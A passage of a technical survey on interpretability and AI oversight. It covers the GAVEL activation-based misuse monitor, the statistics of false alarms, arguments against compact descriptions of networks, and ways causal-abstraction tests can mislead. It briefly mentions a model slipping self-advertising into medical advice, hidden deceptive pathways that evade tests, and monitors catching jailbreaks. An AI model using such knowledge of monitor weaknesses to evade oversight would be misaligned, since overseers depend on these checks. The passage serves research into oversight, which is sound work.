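The rule is also very broad. Taken literally, it covers a newsletter with the words "click here to read more", or a job application that includes a phone number. The elements don't have to occur in the same message, so a poem followed by instructions to click a button in a printer menu would also satisfy it. Yet the rule raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about related subjects. Either those conversations rarely contained such cases, or the detector responds to something narrower than the named elements. In the second case, the rule raises fewer false alarms than its wording would lead one to expect, but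 someone who reads it will misjudge what it covers.

### Results on generated conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the detector on nine types of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each type had 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which were used to set the thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote all the conversations and GPT-5 checked them. Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the detector's training texts, the training and test material may share stylistic habits that real users don't have.

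The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misuse that raises an alarm and the share of harmless conversations that don't. GAVEL averaged 0.96 when monitoring Mistral-7B. A classifier trained directly on activations from the nine types of misuse, without elements or rules, scored 0.92.

Most of that gap comes from two types of misuse. On phishing, the direct classifier scored 0.82 and GAVEL 0.97, and on election propaganda they scored 0.75 and 0.98. Their averages over the other seven types were almost equal, and the direct classifier did better on tax scams and on SQL injection, an attack on databases. The comparison suggests that splitting a type of misuse into elements loses little accuracy and sometimes improves it a lot. Even equal accuracy would be a good result for an overseer who wants readable alarms.

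GAVEL is also fast. Its detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took per token, an increase of less than 1 per cent. The same texts and rules worked for three other models, although each model needed its own detector because its activations are different. The training texts were in English, but GAVEL detected at least 86 per cent of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin for the four types of misuse tested.

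The best evidence for looking inside the model is a comparison with GPT-4, which read the same conversations as text. On straightforward misuse, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL. When the misuse was surrounded by harmless chat, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12 per cent for conversations that reinforce delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85 per cent for every type of misuse. In another test, where a model slipped advertising for itself into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73 per cent of the conversations and GPT-4 detected 24 per cent.

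GAVEL did less well on some material from outside the project. Rozenfeld and colleagues used an automatic tool to write elements and rules for existing collections of harmful text. The resulting monitors detected 91 to 98 per cent of political and hateful content, but only 76 per cent of phishing guidance.

### One true alarm in a hundred

Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran GAVEL on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogueSum. GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8 per cent of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8 per cent of the DialogueSum conversations, compared with 3 per cent and 0 for the direct classifier.

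Whether 8.8 per cent is acceptable depends on how common misuse is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse and GAVEL detects 95 per cent of it. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 involve misuse and 99,900 don't.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (UltraChat) | 95 | 8,791 | 1.1% |
| 0.8% (DialogueSum) | 95 | 799 | 10.6% |

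At the higher rate, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. A monitor that stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt about one harmless conversation in eleven to prevent 95 cases of misuse. It could still be a useful first filter, because a slower check would then examine only 8,886 conversations instead of 100,000, including 95 of the 100 cases of misuse.

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent, or one in 1,050 harmless conversations. A test with 500 harmless conversations can't show whether a monitor has reached that rate, because a monitor at exactly that rate would probably raise no false alarms in the test.

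Sharing rules between organisations could make the problem worse. If 100 rules each raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless conversations, independently, at least one rule would raise a false alarm on about 9.5 per cent of harmless conversations. An overseer who adopts a large public collection of rules would need each one to have a very low false-alarm rate.

### From activations to symbols

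The logic in GAVEL is exact. The phishing rule raises an alarm whenever "create content" and "click or enter" are both true, however unusual the wording. But a trained detector determines whether they are true, and it can be wrong. As with a specification that relies on a neural network to identify harm, a proof about the rules would not cover the detector's mistakes.

The rules also change how the detector's errors add up. If a rule needs two elements and the detector independently finds each one 95 per cent of the time, the rule detects only about 90 per cent of cases. False detections build up over a conversation, because one token is enough to make an element true. If the detector wrongly reports an element at one token in 10,000, it will do so at least once in 18 per cent of conversations with 2,000 tokens. Requiring a second element reduces false alarms, but less for a rule like the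 phishing one, because "create content" is true whenever the model writes a newsletter or a report.

The thresholds matter a great deal too. For online shopping scams, the paper gives false-alarm rates of 0, 4 and 14 per cent in three different comparisons, presumably because the detectors or their thresholds differed. To make the sensitivity easier to adjust, Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a score for rules that require several elements at once:

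score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

where p₁ to pₖ are the elements' probabilities. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.3, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. One missing element therefore lowers the score sharply. But the score can't correct a probability that is confidently wrong.

A model might also misbehave without the internal signature that usually goes with the behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

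*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same weakness in cars and robots, where a neural network turns camera images into statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". Errors in perception carry over into the statements, and later components may then treat a guess as a fact. The paper recommends that the network pass on its uncertainty and output "unknown" when conditions are outside those it was designed for.

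GAVEL's rules could use a third value in the same way. If "create content" is true and everything in the bracket is unknown, the phishing rule's result is also unknown, and a person or a slower program can examine the conversation. If "create content" is false, the result is false whatever the other values are. A box monitor could supply the unknowns by checking whether the current activations resemble any that the detector was trained on. This would add cases to review, and the monitor would still miss an unusual state that fell inside the box.

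## The case that no compact description will hold on every input

Every kind of description so far is readable because it leaves something out. Sceptics doubt this can work for a capable network. They think a large language model performs well because it has stored an enormous number of weak regularities, and that any description short enough to read must drop most of them. Such a description may be right about ordinary inputs, but an overseer can't tell in advance which inputs it gets wrong.

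### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue mainly from size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The weights are about a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, saying that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

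Suppose a model has memorised a million unrelated facts, each with 256 equally likely answers. Specifying one answer takes 8 bits, so a description that reproduces them all needs about 8 million bits on average, whatever notation it uses. That is a megabyte, or several hundred pages of text. A short description such as "the model looks facts up in a table" would be true, but nobody could use it to predict any of the answers.

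The size of the weights is weaker evidence against a compact description than it seems, though. Huang and colleagues could cut a 16-million-line program to three lines because the transformer had a simple task, finding the most frequent character. The length of the shortest possible description depends on how much unrelated information the network's behaviour contains, and a network can have far more weights than it needs. Language requires a lot of unrelated information, but nobody knows how much of it matters for safety.

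Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation keeps general patterns and drops exceptions, but that much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the risky ones. They cite a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset, where it responded to other kinds. They also cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a particular task but did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

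The AI Frontiers article still recommends describing models by patterns of activity across many neurons, and using those patterns to detect, strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself, and GAVEL's rules over named internal states are fairly close to it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to attempts to read out a whole model as a program. But a name such as "threaten" is also a very short description of a pattern of activations, and it can have exceptions too.

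### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (ICLR 2025). Two simple versions show why it can be hard.

Suppose an investigator wants the smallest circuit that gives the network's output on one particular input. Checking a candidate is easy because it takes only one run, but a network with n neurons has 2^n possible circuits, and there may be no quick way to choose among them. For example, suppose each neuron in the first layer stands for a person, and the later layers check whether the people present have every skill on a list. Finding the fewest first-layer neurons that preserve the output then means finding the smallest team with all the skills. This problem, called set cover, is NP-hard, so nobody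 knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most experts believe none exists.

Even checking whether a given circuit matches a network on every input is hard. ReLUs can carry out logical operations. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A network of ReLUs can therefore evaluate any logical formula. An empty circuit, which always gives 0, matches such a network exactly when the formula is false for every combination of inputs. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 combinations, and every known method of checking them needs an exponential search for some formulas.

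These arguments concern the hardest possible networks. They don't show that trained networks are equally hard, or that an overseer needs the smallest circuit when a fairly small one might do. Verifying a ReLU network is also intractable in the worst case, yet α,β-CROWN settled most of the problems in the 2026 competition. Worst-case hardness does rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, which most experts doubt. If an automatic tool returns a circuit quickly, an overseer shouldn't assume that the circuit is the smallest one or that it matches the network on every input.

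### Simplified networks that stop matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simplified networks that match the originals on familiar inputs also match them on unfamiliar ones. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

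They then simplified the attention head in the second layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions in which the vectors compared by the head vary most. The second replaced each of these vectors with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors. Both used a sample of 1,000 training strings. The third used no data and made the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

| Test strings | Original network | With a few directions | With attention to one position |
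|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing | Perfect | Almost always agrees, even with four directions | Agrees |
| New patterns | Almost perfect | Often disagrees and does worse | Agrees |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Disagrees and does worse | Disagrees and does slightly better |

Clustering gave results similar to those in the third column. The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer details that the original network needs for unfamiliar strings. With eight directions, the simplified network did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still did well.

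A simplified network that performs worse than the original may make an overseer too cautious. One that performs better hides the original's failures, and the overseer may approve the original because the simplified version works.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

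There was no clear gap between the network and its simplification on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make the two diverge. The networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, though they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would make the divergence worse. Building the simplification from more varied data might help, but the method may still drop a detail that matters only in rare cases, because it accounts for so little of the variation.

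### Five laws of gravity from one network

The orbit study that Tan and colleagues cite in *SymTorch* is a harder case for anyone who hopes to extract formulas. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions of planets in new systems.

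To see whether the model had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet, using 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then collected its predictions for 1,000 other systems. This should have been an easy test, because the additional training had included two of the true forces from each of these systems, and the test situations were all similar to ones in the training data. They searched for a formula that gave the predicted force in terms of the two masses, m1 and m2, and the distance r. They ran this search five times, each on a different sample of 1,000 predictions.

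| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | m1 · m2 / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m1)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m1)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so it can work on data of this kind.

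All five samples came from the same network with the same weights, so the different formulas don't show that the network switches between five laws. If one short formula described the network well, the search should have kept finding it, as it did in the comparison. The disagreement suggests that none of the five describes the network well and that each partly fits accidents of its sample. An overseer who had seen only one of them would have had a short, readable law that might fail on the next thousand predictions. Repeating the extraction on fresh samples is therefore an easy check, and it would work for automata and programs as well as formulas. The result doesn't rule out every compact description, however, because the search covered only short formulas built from six operations.

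### Replies to the orbit study

Two studies from 2026 dispute what the orbit results show. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the additional training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after additional training of the whole network. A readout from the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the computation.

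Internò and colleagues blame narrow data. In their copy of the additional training set, every star has the same mass, so the network could discard information it needed for other systems. This explanation seems to fit a related experiment on our own solar system better than it fits the five formulas, since Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of varied masses for the formulas. The readout is also far from exact, with an average error of about 25 per cent. The formula fitted to it is 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

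Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, varied how many earlier positions each could use, and measured how well a linear readout could recover the force or the shape of the orbit (a score of 1 would be perfect).

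| Earlier positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformers with 100 positions seem to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, much as Kepler did before Newton. They also predicted orbits more accurately than those with two positions. So a network can have a compact description that isn't the one researchers are looking for. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks they trained to reconstruct the board in the game Othello. The networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

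These replies weaken the inference from "no Newton's law" to "no compact description". But the researchers in both studies knew which quantities to look for, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this. An overseer of a language model usually has no theory like Newton's or Kepler's to suggest what to look for. The difference between Kepler's and Newton's descriptions can also matter in practice, because an ellipse is accurate for one planet and one star but would mislead anyone who used it after a second star had disturbed the orbit.

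### What 10,000 successful tests leave open

Suppose a description agrees with its network on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. By the same arithmetic as for automata, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000 (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003). Over ten million uses, that still allows up to about 3,000 disagreements. The real number may be much lower, even zero, but the overseer can't tell from these tests.

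Even this limit holds only if the mix of inputs stays the same. If the description is wrong about just one unusual type of request, which makes up one in 50,000 of the inputs from which the tests are drawn, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 tests includes it. If attackers then discover this type of request and it grows to a tenth of all use, there will be a million disagreements in ten million uses, more than 300 times the limit.

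Part of the guarantee still holds if the overseer knows how much the mix of inputs can change. If no input becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the rate of disagreement can rise to at most ten times the old limit, or 3 in 1,000. If the system starts receiving inputs that could never have appeared in the tests, the test results no longer limit that rate.

### Choosing the tests

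More tests of the same kind may not help. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give an example with two laws of attraction, one in which the pull weakens with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, and one in which it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. If both pulls are equally strong at a distance of 1, an object can circle at that distance at the same speed under either law. Even a perfect recording of that orbit, however long, would fit both laws.

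But if the experimenter releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. If both laws are equally likely beforehand and the measurement noise is what Yuan and Liu assume, the experimenter can identify the right law from a single release about three times in four, and from ten releases more than 98 per cent of the time.

An overseer can also search for inputs where a description and its network are likely to differ, which is the best reply to the sampling limit. Weiss and colleagues found the errors in their email network this way. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest trying longer, deeper or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. The search is easiest when there are two definite candidates, as with the two laws, because the overseer can calculate where they disagree. It is much harder when nobody knows what the network might be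 doing instead.

A search that finds no failures also doesn't give a failure rate, because its inputs weren't a random sample. It proves that the description matches the network only if it covers every case, as a verifier's search does. An overseer needs random tests to estimate how often a description fails in ordinary use, and targeted tests to find failures that ordinary use rarely reveals.

### Describing only one danger

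Another reply is that overseers don't need a description of the whole network. The million facts in the invented example don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether an agent will delete files without permission. A short rule can cover every dangerous input if some false alarms are acceptable, as with the one-line warning rule for the small network f.

This works when a few conditions identify the danger and false alarms do little harm. It works less well when what counts as dangerous depends on a long list of exceptions, as with harmful advice, and attackers can disguise requests in ways nobody has listed. A description of one behaviour must still hold on every input that could cause that behaviour, so the argument about edge cases still applies on a smaller scale.

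Some people also suggest treating a failure to find a compact description as a warning. This may be reasonable for a small controller with a simple job, where a messy description could mean that the network has learned shortcuts. But decompilation also failed on five networks that did their tasks perfectly. Every current method leaves a substantial part of a large language model unexplained, so these models would always trigger the warning. Comparing versions of the same system would be more useful. If a description matched 95 per cent of the old version's answers but only 80 per cent of the new one's, an overseer would have a good reason to investigate, though not necessarily to worry. For example, a network that switched from calculating forces to fitting ellipses would fail a test for Newton's law even as it became better at predicting orbits.

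## Whether passing a causal test shows how the network computes

A network that adds three numbers a, b and c could compute S = a + b and then add c, or compute T = b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answer for every input, so comparing outputs can't show which one the network uses.

Whether the network computes S or T first can matter when the inputs change, though often it doesn't. Suppose the network was trained on small numbers and can't represent an intermediate result above 20. If it computes S first, it will fail on 15 + 10 + 1, because S is 25. If it computes T first, it will get that sum right but fail on 1 + 10 + 15. The difference also matters to anyone editing the network, who has to know which intermediate result it uses.

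### Swapping an intermediate result

An interchange intervention can sometimes distinguish the two algorithms. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy an internal value from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S is 9 in the source run. Under the algorithm that computes S first, the base run should then output 9 + 3 = 12.

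However, this pair can't distinguish copying S from copying T. T is 11 in the source run, so copying it also gives 12 (1 + 11), and a researcher who copied T by mistake would see the expected answer. Using (4, 5, 8) as the source avoids this, because copying S gives 12 and copying T gives 14.

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap, whereas fidelity compares their answers without any swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that every such intervention has the same effect in both. Beckers and Halpern defined causal abstraction for causal models in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS-20b are the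 same kind of test.

In practice, scores are often below 100 per cent, and a score of 75 per cent is hard to interpret. The network might compute S first for some types of input and T first for others, in which case the two algorithms together could describe it well. Or it might do something else that often gives the same answers. Sorting the failures by type of input would help distinguish these cases.

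### Searching for the place where S is stored

A network may store S across several neurons. For example, if one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c, their average is S. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 17 and 1 on the source input (4, 5, 8). To swap only S, we take S = 9 from the source and keep c = 3 from the base, so we set the neurons to 12 and 6. If the network outputs the first neuron's value, it now outputs 12.

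Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for such combinations automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many dimensions to swap. The program starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation vector. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both vectors, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The researcher then measures how often the output matches the prediction on new pairs.

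But the search is trained to produce the predicted answer, so a high score could mean either that it found where the network stores S or that it found another way to make the network output 12.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

A rotation is a fairly restrictive map, because each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. (They consider only swaps that use values produced by real inputs.) The theorem has five assumptions:

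- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all strings of text can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

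The second assumption means that the activations always identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute S, T or anything else about the input from them. The third means that for any answer the algorithm predicts, some vector makes the later layers give that answer, and the map can turn the swapped values into that vector. The map then does the arithmetic that the test was supposed to find in the network.

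The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete stories such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving something away and names the other one.

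With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy at every size, even though they couldn't do the task. With a rotation, interchange-intervention accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's performance on the task did. It was sometimes higher than the model's task accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can learn part of the task too.

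The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow any map, they can find any algorithm in any network. The paper gives no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough for a computer to list its possible explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

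They first searched for circuits and found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates that fit the activations in 535.8 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 such places with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

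When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons for each gate.

The totals overstate the problem, since they count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. An overseer who only wants to know the algorithm may not care where it is. But some of the explanations do involve different algorithms, and someone planning to edit the network also needs the location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable.

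These networks are far smaller than a language model, and nobody can list every explanation of a large network. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### An unused copy of S

Allowing only linear maps rules out the most extreme cases, but a linear map can still mislead. Suppose the network computes T first and then the total, y = a + T. A spare neuron computes s = a + b, but no other neuron uses its output. Consider a linear map with two coordinates, s and y − s, the second of which always equals c.

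On the base input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and y is 6, so both coordinates are 3. On the source input (4, 5, 8), s is 9. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives 9 and 3, and converting back gives y = 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes this test on every pair of inputs, although it never uses s.

That map isn't a rotation, but a rotation can do almost as well if the spare neuron's activations are large. If the neuron holds 10s, a rotation of about 6 degrees gives 12.08 for this pair, which rounds to the right answer.

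*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) names this problem. In a parasite feature, the map connects a direction in the activations that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, although the network doesn't connect them. The paper's main example adds a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping in the combined value from a sentence about a woman can then make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are", as if gender controlled the verb.

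We could catch that case without looking inside the model, since it still writes "is" after an ordinary sentence about a woman. The adding network is harder to catch because both algorithms compute every sum correctly. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found parasite features when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

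Another check is to switch off the spare neuron by itself. In the adding network this changes nothing, which shows that the network wasn't using it. In a real model the result would probably be less clear, because few directions are completely unused.

### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it may also activate a normally inactive part of the network, and that part may produce the expected answer.

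To find out whether anyone could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. After each of about 1.4 million interventions, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed.

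Measuring how far an intervention moves activations from their usual values can fail to reveal that it succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task that involved choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of this distance did worse than guessing in every model. The interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than the genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen got better results from the layers after the intervention. They limited each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. When individual neurons had left their normal range, a success that depended on a hidden pathway scored higher than a genuine one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the figure for the three larger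 models fell to between 39 and 70 per cent, and guessing would give 50. A more elaborate version of the test helped in some of these cases, but no version was reliable.

On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on hidden pathways of the detectable kind. This result shows how the search behaves when such a pathway exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models contain one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task when the researchers kept the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. All these figures could be too low, because the check can miss abnormal combinations.

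### Tests that are harder to pass

The result for untrained models looks much less alarming when the map is tested on new names. In the main experiment, the test stories were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a flexible map no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and a linear map did fairly well. So researchers should test a map on new content as well as new sentences. They can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the score comes from the map alone.

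Neither precaution would reveal that the copy of S is unused. The copy holds the right value for every sum, and an untrained network would have no total for the map to change.

There is also a case for using only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks do store some information that way. If this continues to hold, the restriction will exclude few of the causal variables in large language models, though it will still allow parasite features.

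Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the simplest, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose asking whether an explanation is hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make it fit worse or become more complicated. An account that relies on a very flexible map does badly by this standard, because the researcher could replace S with T, retrain the map and get the same score.

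Researchers can also make a more modest claim. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, look for the smallest set of components, such as attention heads, that carries the information needed for an answer. They swap the components' activations directly, so there is no trained map that could do the work. They also calculate how many interventions a claim needs. If D is the average evidence that each intervention gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, and α is the acceptable chance of a false claim, the experiment needs on average at least

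log(1/α) / D

interventions. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number is enough. This happens when two networks have the same outputs and the experimenter can see only the outputs. In one such pair, recording a single internal unit was enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven language models in advance, along with the expected cost of testing each one, and confirmed 220. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads is enough. Several sets can satisfy the same claim, so confirming it doesn't require a unique explanation. The result also may not carry over to another model. On a task much like the one with Juana and Kristi, six models of the same design were all about 99 per cent accurate, but one needed three heads and the other five needed two.

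### Which tasks need the mechanism

If several explanations pass every test, an overseer can sometimes accept them all. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, in which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it.

An abstraction can predict what a system will do on familiar inputs without identifying the right mechanism. A monitor can also work without it, because it only has to raise an alarm at the right times. For example, a threat detector could respond to a side effect of threatening and still be useful, as long as the side effect keeps occurring. A proof also holds even if the explanation behind it is false.

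Editing falls in between. If the aim is to change a model's answer, researchers can test directly whether the edit works and what else it changes. Removing a behaviour is riskier. Suppose a feature called "intends to deceive" passes the interchange test but, like the unused copy of S, plays no part in the model's normal computation. Deleting it would leave the deception in place, even though swapping its value had changed the model's answers.

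To explain an incident, an investigator needs to know what caused the output on that particular run. Ruling out a hidden mechanism is even harder, because a network can behave well and pass causal tests while still containing a pathway that stays inactive until some rare input triggers it.

Even then, an overseer only has to rule out the descriptions that would give the wrong answer to her question. If she wants to know whether the adding network can handle 15 + 1 + 10, it doesn't matter which algorithm it uses, because S is 16 and T is 11, both below the limit of 20. The algorithms disagree on 15 + 10 + 1, but running that sum would decide between them. She needs evidence from inside the network when the deciding input is too dangerous to run or nobody knows what it is.

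## Whether symbolic descriptions help overseers catch more

An overseer who only needs an alarm at the right time may not care whether a symbolic description has the right mechanism, and she may not need the description at all if something simpler catches as much. With a language model, she has three obvious alternatives. She can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or have a second language model judge a record of its actions. She can also train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high.

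Reading a model's written reasoning takes the least effort, but it works only as long as the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable. If that trend continues, overseers will depend more on the other methods.

### Sparse features against a linear probe

In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, meaning text designed to get round a model's safety training. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked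 the model to do something like rewrite it in capital letters.

The researchers expected the sparse autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that can use only a few features should be less able to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe instead did better than the autoencoder features on unfamiliar prompts. Accuracy here is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. A combination of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

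Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had lost information that mattered mainly for detecting new kinds of attack. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

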